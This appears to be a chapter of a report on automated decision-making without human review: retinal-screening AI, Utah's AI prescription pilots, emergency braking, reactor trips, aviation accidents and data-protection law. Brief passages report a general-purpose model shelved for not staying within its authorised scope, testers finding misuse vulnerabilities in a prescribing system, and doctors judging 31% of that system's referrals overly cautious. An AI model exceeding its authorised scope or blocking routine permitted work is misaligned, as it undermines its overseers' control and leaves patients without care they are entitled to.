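In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised software called IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen adults for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor interpreting the images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. A member of the clinic's staff photographs the patient's eyes. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, it recommends referring the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends another screening in 12 months. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor to analyse.

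The FDA authorised the software for one model of camera and told clinics not to use it on certain patients, including pregnant women and people with persistent vision loss. If clinics observe these limits, the conditions of use stay close to those of the trial.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) describes the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. Clinic staff took the photographs that the software analysed after a standard training course. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs and scans of the same eyes, which a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded. The software therefore had to match a standard based on better images than its own.

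The software detected 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity), against a target of 85%. It cleared 90.7% of people without the disease (its specificity), against a target of 82.5%. It could grade the photographs of 96.1% of participants. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, but he and his colleagues set the targets in advance and did not grade the reference images themselves.

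If 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease, then at these rates the software would correctly refer 87 out of 1,000 patients, miss 13, and refer 84 who don't have it. Nearly half of the referrals would be unnecessary. That is tolerable because a positive result leads only to an examination, and a specialist decides on any treatment. The 13 missed patients are worse off, since nobody looks at their images and they may wait a year for the next screening. But retinopathy usually progresses slowly, and many people with diabetes would otherwise not have been screened at all.

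The FDA later cleared two other companies' systems for the same purpose, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In 2024 it cleared AEYE-DS for use with a handheld camera. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, proposed in July 2026 to move retinal AI and other diagnostic software to a new payment track, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

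### Prescription renewals in Utah

Renewing a prescription looks like another narrow task. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic, a telehealth company, handles renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The system may not start or change a treatment, and it may renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190, which excludes controlled substances.

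The patient first proves their identity and photographs the label on the medicine. The system checks the prescription against a national database of dispensed drugs and then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor, for instance if it detects conflicting information. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

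The agreement reduces human review in three stages. Doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before it takes effect, and every decision for the next 1,000 after it takes effect. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead says the company samples 10% of cases in the second stage. According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), the pilot was still in its first stage in October 2026, and a doctor had to approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The pilot had therefore not yet tested the system without prior review.

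Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The system referred the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

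The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. A bigger problem is that the doctors judged each renewal using information the AI had gathered, with its recommendation in front of them. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, a doctor could agree with its recommendation and both would be wrong. Automation bias also usually arises when reviewers can see the machine's recommendation. The eye trial avoided both problems because the reading centre had its own images of each patient.

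Doctronic's application to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by the company's founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The 91% agreement on actual renewals in the pilot is not directly comparable, because the study measured agreement on a different task, but it suggests that the study was a poor guide to the system's performance in the pilot.

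Many doctors think the task only looks narrow. The American College of Physicians argues that renewals are often complex, since they can depend on laboratory results, other illnesses and changes in the patient's condition. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot, but the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was safe because a doctor reviewed every decision. This is a good defence of the first stage, but it doesn't support moving to the later ones.

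In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded part of the objection. A record of dispensed drugs doesn't show blood pressure, recent test results, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or a hospital doctor's instruction to stop taking a drug. The office also accepted that this information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

The office nevertheless decided not to require access to a patient's full health record. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could shut many of them out. Pharmacists in the state can already issue an emergency refill based on the dispensing record. The office also argued that the drug list excludes the medicines for which a full record would matter most. Yet the list attached to the agreement includes metformin, a diabetes drug that appears in the same memorandum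 as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant.

The memorandum recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list and requiring extra questions before the system renews blood thinners. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before the launch and left flecainide on it. They had set the system's limits incorrectly, and the error was corrected only after public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards.

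### Wider uses and broader decisions

A system that is narrow when regulators approve it may not stay that way. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. His co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found some referrals too cautious, which in Chow's terms means lowering the threshold. Lowering it may be right if the referrals are unnecessary, but Doctronic pays for referrals while patients bear most of the harm from bad renewals, so the company has an incentive to set the threshold too low. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Oskowitz also envisages handing the system tasks such as ordering tests and analysing the results.

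Utah went further in October 2026 by letting an app from Nolla Health write first-time prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app can choose from only eight drugs, all applied to the skin. Its list is much shorter than Doctronic's, but the app assesses the patient's face and starts a treatment, which Doctronic's system is not allowed to do. According to Holland & Knight, to move to a stage with less review, the app must agree with the reviewing doctors in at least 95% of cases and miss no patient who should have gone straight to a doctor. Doctronic's 91% would not have met the first requirement.

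Expansion is easier to defend if each new use must pass its own test, and Utah has partly adopted this approach. A second renewal pilot, by August AI, starts with about 148 drugs, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. It adds outside evaluators and a formula for rating the risk of each type of prescription, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

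A component with a narrow task can also determine a much broader decision, as SCHUFA's score did for loans. Automated prescription renewals do this less obviously, because approving a refill by software also means that no doctor will speak to the patient that month. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A test of whether the refill was appropriate would not detect this missed chance, so testers need to follow what happens to patients afterwards.

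### A general-purpose model with one task

Doctronic's system uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. A large language model can produce text on almost any subject, so it is debatable whether giving it a single task makes it narrow.

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published a consultation draft on the right to an explanation. According to an article on Mondaq, the draft suggests that an organisation using an opaque language model may find it practically impossible to make automated decisions that comply with the law. The article calls this one of the strictest positions so far, but argues that the law doesn't generally demand a perfect explanation and that an organisation can still explain what data it used, which policies and controls applied, and how it validated the model. Such an explanation may satisfy a regulator, but it wouldn't tell a patient which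 of their answers caused the system to refuse their renewal.

A system can be opaque and still be narrow. The network that grades retinas is opaque, but it can return only a few results. A language model's task is often defined only by an instruction, which the model may not keep to. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is second-hand evidence about one model, but it is a reason not to treat an instruction as a fixed set of actions.

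Designers can instead use the surrounding software to limit what the model can do. If that software accepts only "renew" or "refer" and checks every drug against the list, the model can't prescribe an opioid, whatever the patient types. Doctronic's system has hard stops to prevent it from dispensing controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system still found potential vulnerabilities, although the office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely.

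Inputs are harder to bound because patients can describe the same dizziness in more ways than testers can try. Designers could replace the conversation with fixed questions and tick boxes, but they would lose much of the reason for using a language model, and a patient with an unusual problem might find no box for it. Conditions of use are also less stable if a supplier can update the underlying model, because earlier test results may not apply to the new version. A language model with fixed actions is therefore narrower than a chatbot but less narrow than the eye-screening software, and an organisation that wants to run it without prior review would have to retest the whole system after each update.

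## Safety-critical control, where a person would be too slow

Some harms happen before a person could finish reviewing a decision to prevent them. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. Engineers often assume that a driver needs about 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard, decide to brake and press the pedal, though real reaction times vary a lot. In that time the car travels about 21 metres before it begins to slow, and it then needs roughly another 12 metres to stop on a dry road.

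Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car. A human driver would hit them before touching the brake, but software that brakes after 0.3 seconds would stop the car nearly 4 metres short of them.

The time available for review is the gap between the first sign of danger and the last moment at which acting still prevents the harm. For the car, this gap is

*w* = (*d* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v*

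where *d* is the distance to the pedestrian, *v* is the speed and *a* is the rate at which the brakes slow the car. With 20 metres, 13.9 metres a second and 8 m/s², the gap is 0.57 seconds. Nobody could examine a proposal to brake in that time, so a rule that required approval would have the same effect as a ban on automatic braking. In the cost formula for review, *r* includes the cost of delay, and here the delay costs as much as the crash. Prior review therefore can't pay, however good the reviewer is.

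The need for speed justifies removing human review only when a person could not react in time. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, an attentive driver has 2 seconds and can brake without help. Even where a person would be too slow, the software is not necessarily safe, so engineers need other grounds for trusting it.

### Emergency braking

An automatic emergency brake uses radar, cameras or both to detect vehicles and people ahead, and divides their distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. If that time gets too short, it warns the driver and then brakes, or adds force if the driver is already braking too gently. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that requires these systems in new cars, treats the warning,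 automatic braking and added force as a single system.

The warning rarely gives the driver enough time to respond. Many countries approve cars under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020). Its original text, since amended, requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before automatic braking starts, if the system can predict a collision with another car that early. A car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in that time, and a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react won't have responded before the braking starts. Drivers can interrupt the braking, for instance by pressing the accelerator hard, but it starts without their consent. A 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026), would clarify the timing of the warning and allow short periods of stronger braking while it sounds.

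Regulators set different requirements for automatic emergency braking. The original UN text requires a car to avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to about 40 km/h, but a car travelling at 60 km/h may still hit the stationary one at 35 km/h. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car to stop without contact from up to 80 km/h if the driver doesn't brake, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver does.

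The US standard also limits needless braking. In one test, the car approaches a steel plate like those that cover trenches in roadworks, and the system may not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. The system must also check itself continuously for faults, including blocked sensors, and light a warning lamp if it finds one. Manufacturers may give police forces a way to switch it off, but ordinary drivers can disable it only in special situations such as towing. The UN text lets manufacturers provide an off switch if it takes at least two deliberate actions and doesn't work above 10 km/h.

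Passing these tests is limited evidence of how a car will perform in traffic. Testers run them on a dry, even surface, with clean sensors and no rain or fog. They run the tests with another vehicle in daylight.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 US states. PARTS is a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, and MITRE, a separate organisation that runs it, did the analysis. Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often, and the reduction was 55% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries. The newest generation of systems achieved a 53% reduction, compared with 44% for the oldest.

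Pedestrian braking achieved much less, reducing frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5%. An earlier estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which NHTSA cites, put the reduction in pedestrian crashes at 25–27%. PARTS knew whether a car was built with the system but not whether the system was on when the car crashed, so its figures may understate the effect of a system that is on.

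In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for the US automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light. Low light matters because 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The carmakers' trade association had challenged the standard itself in court, and that case was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

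Needless braking worries truck drivers in particular. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for the trucking industry, reports 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks that braked with no obstacle ahead. Some drivers said their trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane, and others blamed overpass shadows or guardrails on bends. The complaints don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported, but they do show that stopping can itself create a hazard.

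An automatic braking system that prevents about half of rear-end crashes is worth having because the driver is still driving. If the system misses an obstacle, the people in the car are no worse off than without it, provided the driver hasn't become careless. If it brakes for a shadow, it creates a new danger. A high rate of prevented crashes is therefore not enough to show that the system can safely act alone.

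### Shutting down a reactor

A nuclear reactor's protection system compares measurements of power, temperature, pressure and coolant flow with fixed limits. Many pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, have four separate sets of instruments. If at least two of the four show a value beyond its limit, the system cuts the current to the electromagnets that hold the control rods above the core. The rods fall into the core by gravity and absorb neutrons, which stops the chain reaction within a few seconds.

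Under the two-out-of-four rule, one broken instrument can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. The magnets need current to hold the rods up, so a power cut also shuts the reactor down.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design criteria require a reactor's protection system to start automatically. No single failure may disable it, and if parts of it fail, it must end up in a safe or otherwise acceptable state. Once a shutdown has begun, it must run to completion. Operators can start one by hand but can't casually cancel one the system has started. A driver, by contrast, can interrupt an emergency brake.

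A 1999 reliability study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that protection systems at US reactors built by Westinghouse would fail about twice in every 100,000 times they were needed if no operator intervened. The estimate came from component records because such failures are too rare to count directly. One did occur at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983. Either of two circuit breakers could have shut down the reactor by cutting the current that held up its control rods, but both stuck. The second breaker added little protection because it had the same weakness as the first. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later.

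### Ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. An unconscious pilot can't approve anything, so the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes control for a few seconds.

The software continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. When this escape path is about to come within a safety margin of the terrain on a digital map, the system rolls the aircraft level, pulls up at about 5 g, then hands control back. Calculating the escape path lets the system wait until almost the last moment, by which time a pilot who was awake would normally have turned away.

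The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to not interfere with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. A pilot who is awake can override it. No civil regulation covers the system, and the US Air Force approves it under its own airworthiness process.

The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014 and by 2019 credited it with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots. In one recording, an instructor is still shouting at his unconscious student to recover when the system pulls the aircraft out of its dive. These rescues are weaker evidence than the PARTS study because they have no comparison group. But investigators can reconstruct each flight from recorded data, and there is little doubt that an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would have crashed without the system.

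### What replaces the reviewer

People still make judgements about these systems, but before any emergency. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, listing what could go wrong, how bad it would be and how often it might happen. They then choose a safe state, such as a shut-down reactor, and design the system to reach it when something fails. They add redundancy so that one broken part doesn't disable the protection. Finally, they set how reliable the protection must be, based on the harm its failure would cause.

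IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software, expresses the last requirement in four safety integrity levels. For functions needed no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range of average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function doesn't work when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Failures |
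|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | one in 10 to 100 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | one in 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | one in 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | one in 10,000 to 100,000 |

For functions that work more often or continuously, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead.

Consider a valve that should close if the pressure in a tank gets too high. It normally stays open, so if it jams, nobody notices until there is an emergency or a test. Let λ be the rate of such dangerous undetected failures per hour, and *T* the number of hours between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the valve has jammed is zero. It grows to about λ*T* just before the next test, so the average is about half of that:

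PFD ≈ λ*T*/2

If λ is 10⁻⁶ an hour and engineers test the valve once a year (8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0044, which falls in the level 2 band. The valve would fail in about one emergency in 230. Monthly tests would lower the figure to about 0.0004, in the level 3 band. The approximation assumes that λ*T* is small, that each test finds every failure, and that repairs take almost no time.

A second valve helps if either can do the job alone. If their failures are independent, the PFD is about (λ*T*)²/3, or 0.00003 with yearly tests. But if 5% of failures affect both valves at once, for example because the same residue clogs them, these shared failures add about 0.0002 to the PFD, roughly nine times as much as the independent ones. In that case, using a different kind of valve would help more than adding a third of the same kind, as the breakers at Salem also suggest.

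These calculations cover only random hardware failure. If an engineer sets the pressure limit too high, the valve will stay open in every emergency below that limit, and a test of whether it can close won't reveal the mistake. IEC 61508 has rules on how developers specify, write and check a system, which are meant to prevent design errors. It has no formula for converting good practice into a probability of failure, so a low PFD doesn't prove that the designers understood the hazard.

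### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Each had a collision avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other instructs its crew to descend. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

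About 43 seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller told the passenger jet's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The passenger crew had already begun to descend and kept descending, and the controller repeated his instruction. The cargo crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

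The controller was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance work had degraded his radar's conflict warnings. He didn't know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS. The rules at the time were also unclear about whether a crew should follow TCAS or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization later made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it.

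The Überlingen collision is evidence against letting a person overrule a system that has better information, especially when the solution requires two parties to each do their part. It is weaker evidence for removing the person altogether, because the crew had more than half a minute, and a trained crew with a clear rule could have climbed in time. Some Airbus aircraft now carry out the TCAS instruction through the autopilot, but pilots of many other aircraft still fly it by hand.

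### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position on the wing made a stall more likely in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was pointing too steeply into the airflow. MCAS reacted to faulty sensor readings on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

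*Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* traces the failure to several design choices. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the first flight the two readings differed by about 20 degrees even while the aircraft taxied, so simply comparing them would have exposed the fault. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and pulling back on the control column didn't stop it. Boeing had deliberately left MCAS out of the information it gave pilots.

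Boeing assumed that pilots would correct an MCAS failure, so it did not classify such a failure as critical. A US congressional investigation found in 2020 that the company had expected pilots to respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. The faulty sensor also set off simultaneous warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast. The retired airline captain Chesley Sullenberger recreated the emergency in a simulator and concluded that crews "could have run out of time and altitude". The writer William Langewiesche put more weight on the crews' performance. Even if better pilots might have recovered, the design relied on a speed of response that Boeing had reason to doubt.

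People who are too slow to approve an action may also be too slow to undo it, so the need for speed can be a reason against automation as well as for it. An organisation that automates because people react too slowly can't rely on them to correct the software's mistakes in time.

The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and acts only if they agree. Doing nothing when they disagree is a sensible fallback because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. When it does act, it acts once, and the pilot can always counter it with the control column.

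Cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises have a similar weakness. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* cites long-term studies in which drivers looked away from the road more as they got used to such systems. Some drivers also have an incentive to trick the sensors that check their attention, because supervising is tiring. Automatic emergency braking depends less on this supervision because the driver still has to steer and watch the road.

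### When part of the system has learned its task

Many emergency brakes use neural networks to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. Developers train these networks on labelled examples instead of writing rules, which makes it harder to apply the methods of functional safety, the branch of engineering that IEC 61508 covers. An engineer can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it fulfils, but cannot do the same for each of a network's millions of numerical weights, and nobody has written down exactly what makes a shape a pedestrian.

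A neural network that detects people can miss someone while every circuit is working, so a hardware failure rate doesn't measure this kind of error. A second copy of the network doesn't help, because it will miss the same person. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

Developers could try to measure the error rate by testing. If a system runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* an hour. For a function in continuous use, safety integrity level 3 allows fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. Demonstrating this takes about 30 million hours without a failure, or more than 3,400 years of continuous driving for one car. A fleet of 10,000 cars could do it in 3,000 hours each, but the result would apply only if the test roads resembled those where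 the cars will later be used.

Newer standards are meant to fill the gap with other kinds of evidence. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, the second needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a road-vehicle specification also published in 2024, developers set requirements for the training data, argue from evidence that the remaining errors are tolerable, and monitor the component after release.

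Aviation regulators have been more cautious about software that acts alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal guidance based on this work.

None of these documents gives an equivalent of λ*T*/2 for a neural network. Engineers therefore often surround the network with simpler components that they can analyse. For example, a car might brake at full force only after radar confirms an obstacle. This reduces needless braking, but if the radar misses a pedestrian whom the camera has detected, the check prevents the full braking that would have saved them. Such checks are most useful when the system can switch to a safe state if its components disagree.

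### Where speed is not enough

A safe state can depend on other equipment continuing to work. A shut-down reactor still needs cooling because it goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, initially about 6–7% of its full power. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the three operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. That was the correct decision, but the tsunami that followed knocked out the power for cooling, and all three cores melted.

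Some decisions have no safe state. If an air defence battery fires on a friendly aircraft, it can kill the crew, but if it holds fire, a missile may kill the people it protects. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had little time to check before they fired. Full automation would have saved some seconds, but it would have acted on the same wrong classification. A short deadline makes accurate identification more important in such cases, but it doesn't make the system more accurate.

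A shortage of time can also result from somebody's choice. If the car in the first example travels at 30 km/h instead of 50, the time before it must brake grows from 0.57 to 1.9 seconds, and a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop. A town can therefore protect pedestrians with a lower speed limit, better software, or both. Anyone who argues that people are too slow should first show that the process cannot be slowed down.

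Large numbers of cases create a different kind of pressure. Reviewing a million files may be slow and expensive, but an agency can hire more staff, review fewer files or leave the existing outcome in place until someone has looked, as the Australian agencies could have done with the welfare payments. A driver who needs to brake for a pedestrian can't delay the decision. Card payments fall somewhere between the two, since a bank has only moments to answer the shop, but a refusal can leave a customer without petrol or medicine they need.

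## Authorisation by law

A public agency has only the powers that the law gives it, so it needs legal permission to let software decide to stop a benefit or impose a tax penalty, however accurate the software is. Companies don't exercise public power, but the EU and the UK set legal conditions for their automated decisions too. Road-safety law specifies how well a car's automatic emergency brake must work, but the question of legal authority to brake doesn't arise.

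### Why accuracy is not enough

Statutes usually give a power to a particular official or office. In 2017 a British tax tribunal cancelled a company's penalty for filing its return late, because the statute required an officer to impose it and a computer had done so. It made no difference whether the computer had calculated the right amount.

The same gap can hurt the person who relies on a computer's answer. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter offering to settle his debt for a lump sum that appeared to include the interest. He paid it, and the tax office later demanded the interest. The Federal Court held by two to one that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest.

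A statute can settle in advance what legal authority an automated decision has and who is responsible for it. Australian social security law lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each decision as the head's own. Technical permission can't settle these questions, including for AI agents, which are programs that choose and take actions without a person approving each one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing protocols can establish that an agent has technical authorisation to act, but not under what legal authority it acts or who is responsible for it.

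People also need to know the rules that apply to them. The Polish software for sorting job seekers had a basis in statute, but the statute let a minister decide which personal data the software would use. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the legislature had to decide this itself, and the government later abolished the profiling. A legislature can also impose limits that an agency might not choose, such as a ban on using certain data or a delay before stopping a payment.

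A law can authorise a bad system. After several disputes over computer-issued penalties, the UK Parliament passed a law in 2020 that lets the tax authority do by computer anything an officer may do. The law applied retroactively, so most of the old penalties became valid, although nobody had reviewed whether they were fair.

Defenders of the criterion can reply that they never meant legal authorisation to be enough by itself, and that courts can test the authorising law against a higher one. The Dutch legislature authorised SyRI, a system that linked government records to find people likely to commit benefit fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped its use because the legislation breached the right to private life by making the system too hard to understand or check. But a bad law can authorise a bad system for a long time if nobody challenges it. SyRI's legislation had been in force for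 about six years when the court ruled, and the court acted only because campaigners and two citizens sued.

### Prohibition, permission and grading by impact

The EU, the UK and Canada start from different positions. In the EU, the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the person.
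- The person has given explicit consent.

The exceptions are narrow. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants might need software to draw up a shortlist, but it did not regard automation as necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. Consent is valid only if the person can refuse without suffering for it, which is seldom true of someone claiming a benefit, so public agencies usually need a law that authorises the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, also require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

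The UK had the same rule until February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. An organisation may now automate a significant decision on almost any lawful basis for using personal data, if it tells people about the decision and lets them challenge it. The ICO notes one exception, "recognised legitimate interests", which is a list of approved public-interest purposes for which an organisation doesn't have to weigh its aims against the effect on the people concerned.

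The Act keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, which UK law calls special category data. An organisation may base an automated decision on it entirely or partly only under one of these conditions:

- The decision rests entirely on the person's explicit consent.
- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person, and one of the substantial public interest conditions in UK law applies.
- The law requires or authorises the decision, and one of those conditions applies.

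Suppose a lender's software refuses loans without human review. In the EU, the lender must show that automation is necessary for the contract, obtain explicit consent or rely on a law that authorises the decision. In the UK, it can rely on its legitimate interest in lending safely, as long as that interest outweighs the effect on applicants. If the software uses applicants' medical records, however, the UK lender must follow rules much like the EU's.

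Permission under data protection law doesn't override other laws. Many lenders would refer doubtful applications to a person, in line with Chow's rule, but Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unequal Uncertainty* that this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups on which the software has little data. One applicant may therefore get a quick answer while another, equally creditworthy, faces a longer wait and the varying judgement of a loan officer. Sargeant and colleagues studied software that advises loan officers, and they consider it legally safer in that setting to show every prediction and flag the uncertain ones. A lender that has removed its loan officers can't do this, but its referrals could create the same disparity.

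Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the government revised in June 2025, applies to most federal departments but not to companies. It covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them, so a department can't avoid it by having someone sign the results. The department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and likely effects. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels, from level I for slight, brief and reversible effects to level IV for very serious and irreversible ones. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

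Level III begins above 50% of the maximum score. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, the system's score falls by 15%, which is enough to move a system at 55% to level II. Precautions such as consultation and good records can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision, even though a wrong decision would do just as much harm. Departments also fill in the questionnaire themselves, and a lower level means less work for them.

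The directive restricts automation but, as an internal government policy, does not authorise it. A department still needs a legal power to automate decisions. Canada's immigration act, for example, lets officers use automated systems to make decisions.

| | EU | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibition with exceptions | Permission with safeguards | Depends on the level of impact |
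| Applies to | Public bodies and companies | Public bodies and companies | Most federal departments |
| Covers software that only assists a person | No | No | Yes |
| Strictest rule | For sensitive data | For sensitive data | A person decides at levels III and IV |

The European and British rules are stricter for certain kinds of data, while the Canadian directive is stricter for decisions that could do more harm. The Canadian approach better fits the reasons for wanting human review, since a wrongly cancelled pension is just as serious if the software used only names and dates. But it depends on departments honestly assessing the potential harm in advance.

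### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the aim as a move away from a general ban. The article would have permitted automated decisions under conditions, rather than prohibiting them with exceptions. It would also have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision.

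The second change matters more in practice. A person can assess any loan application, given enough time, so if "necessary" is read very strictly, automation is never necessary for a loan and the contract exception is useless. The Commission wanted companies to be more certain that they could rely on the exception.

European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026), a network of civil liberties groups, opposed both changes, arguing that they would weaken Article 22 as a safeguard and give companies much more latitude. Its policy officer Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal told Vorniceanu (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, the company can justify automation simply by building a business that relies on it. For example, a lender that chooses to promise answers in ten seconds would need software to keep that promise.

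Governments negotiate their common position on EU laws in the Council of the EU. The Council's first compromise draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), is dated 20 February. It deleted the Commission's change and kept the prohibition, according to the German news article *Datenschutz-Reform*. EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the deleted amendment to Article 22 returned in April in a milder form. It kept the prohibition and the wording of the three exceptions, and moved the looser view of necessity to a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides courts in interpreting a law but can't override its articles.

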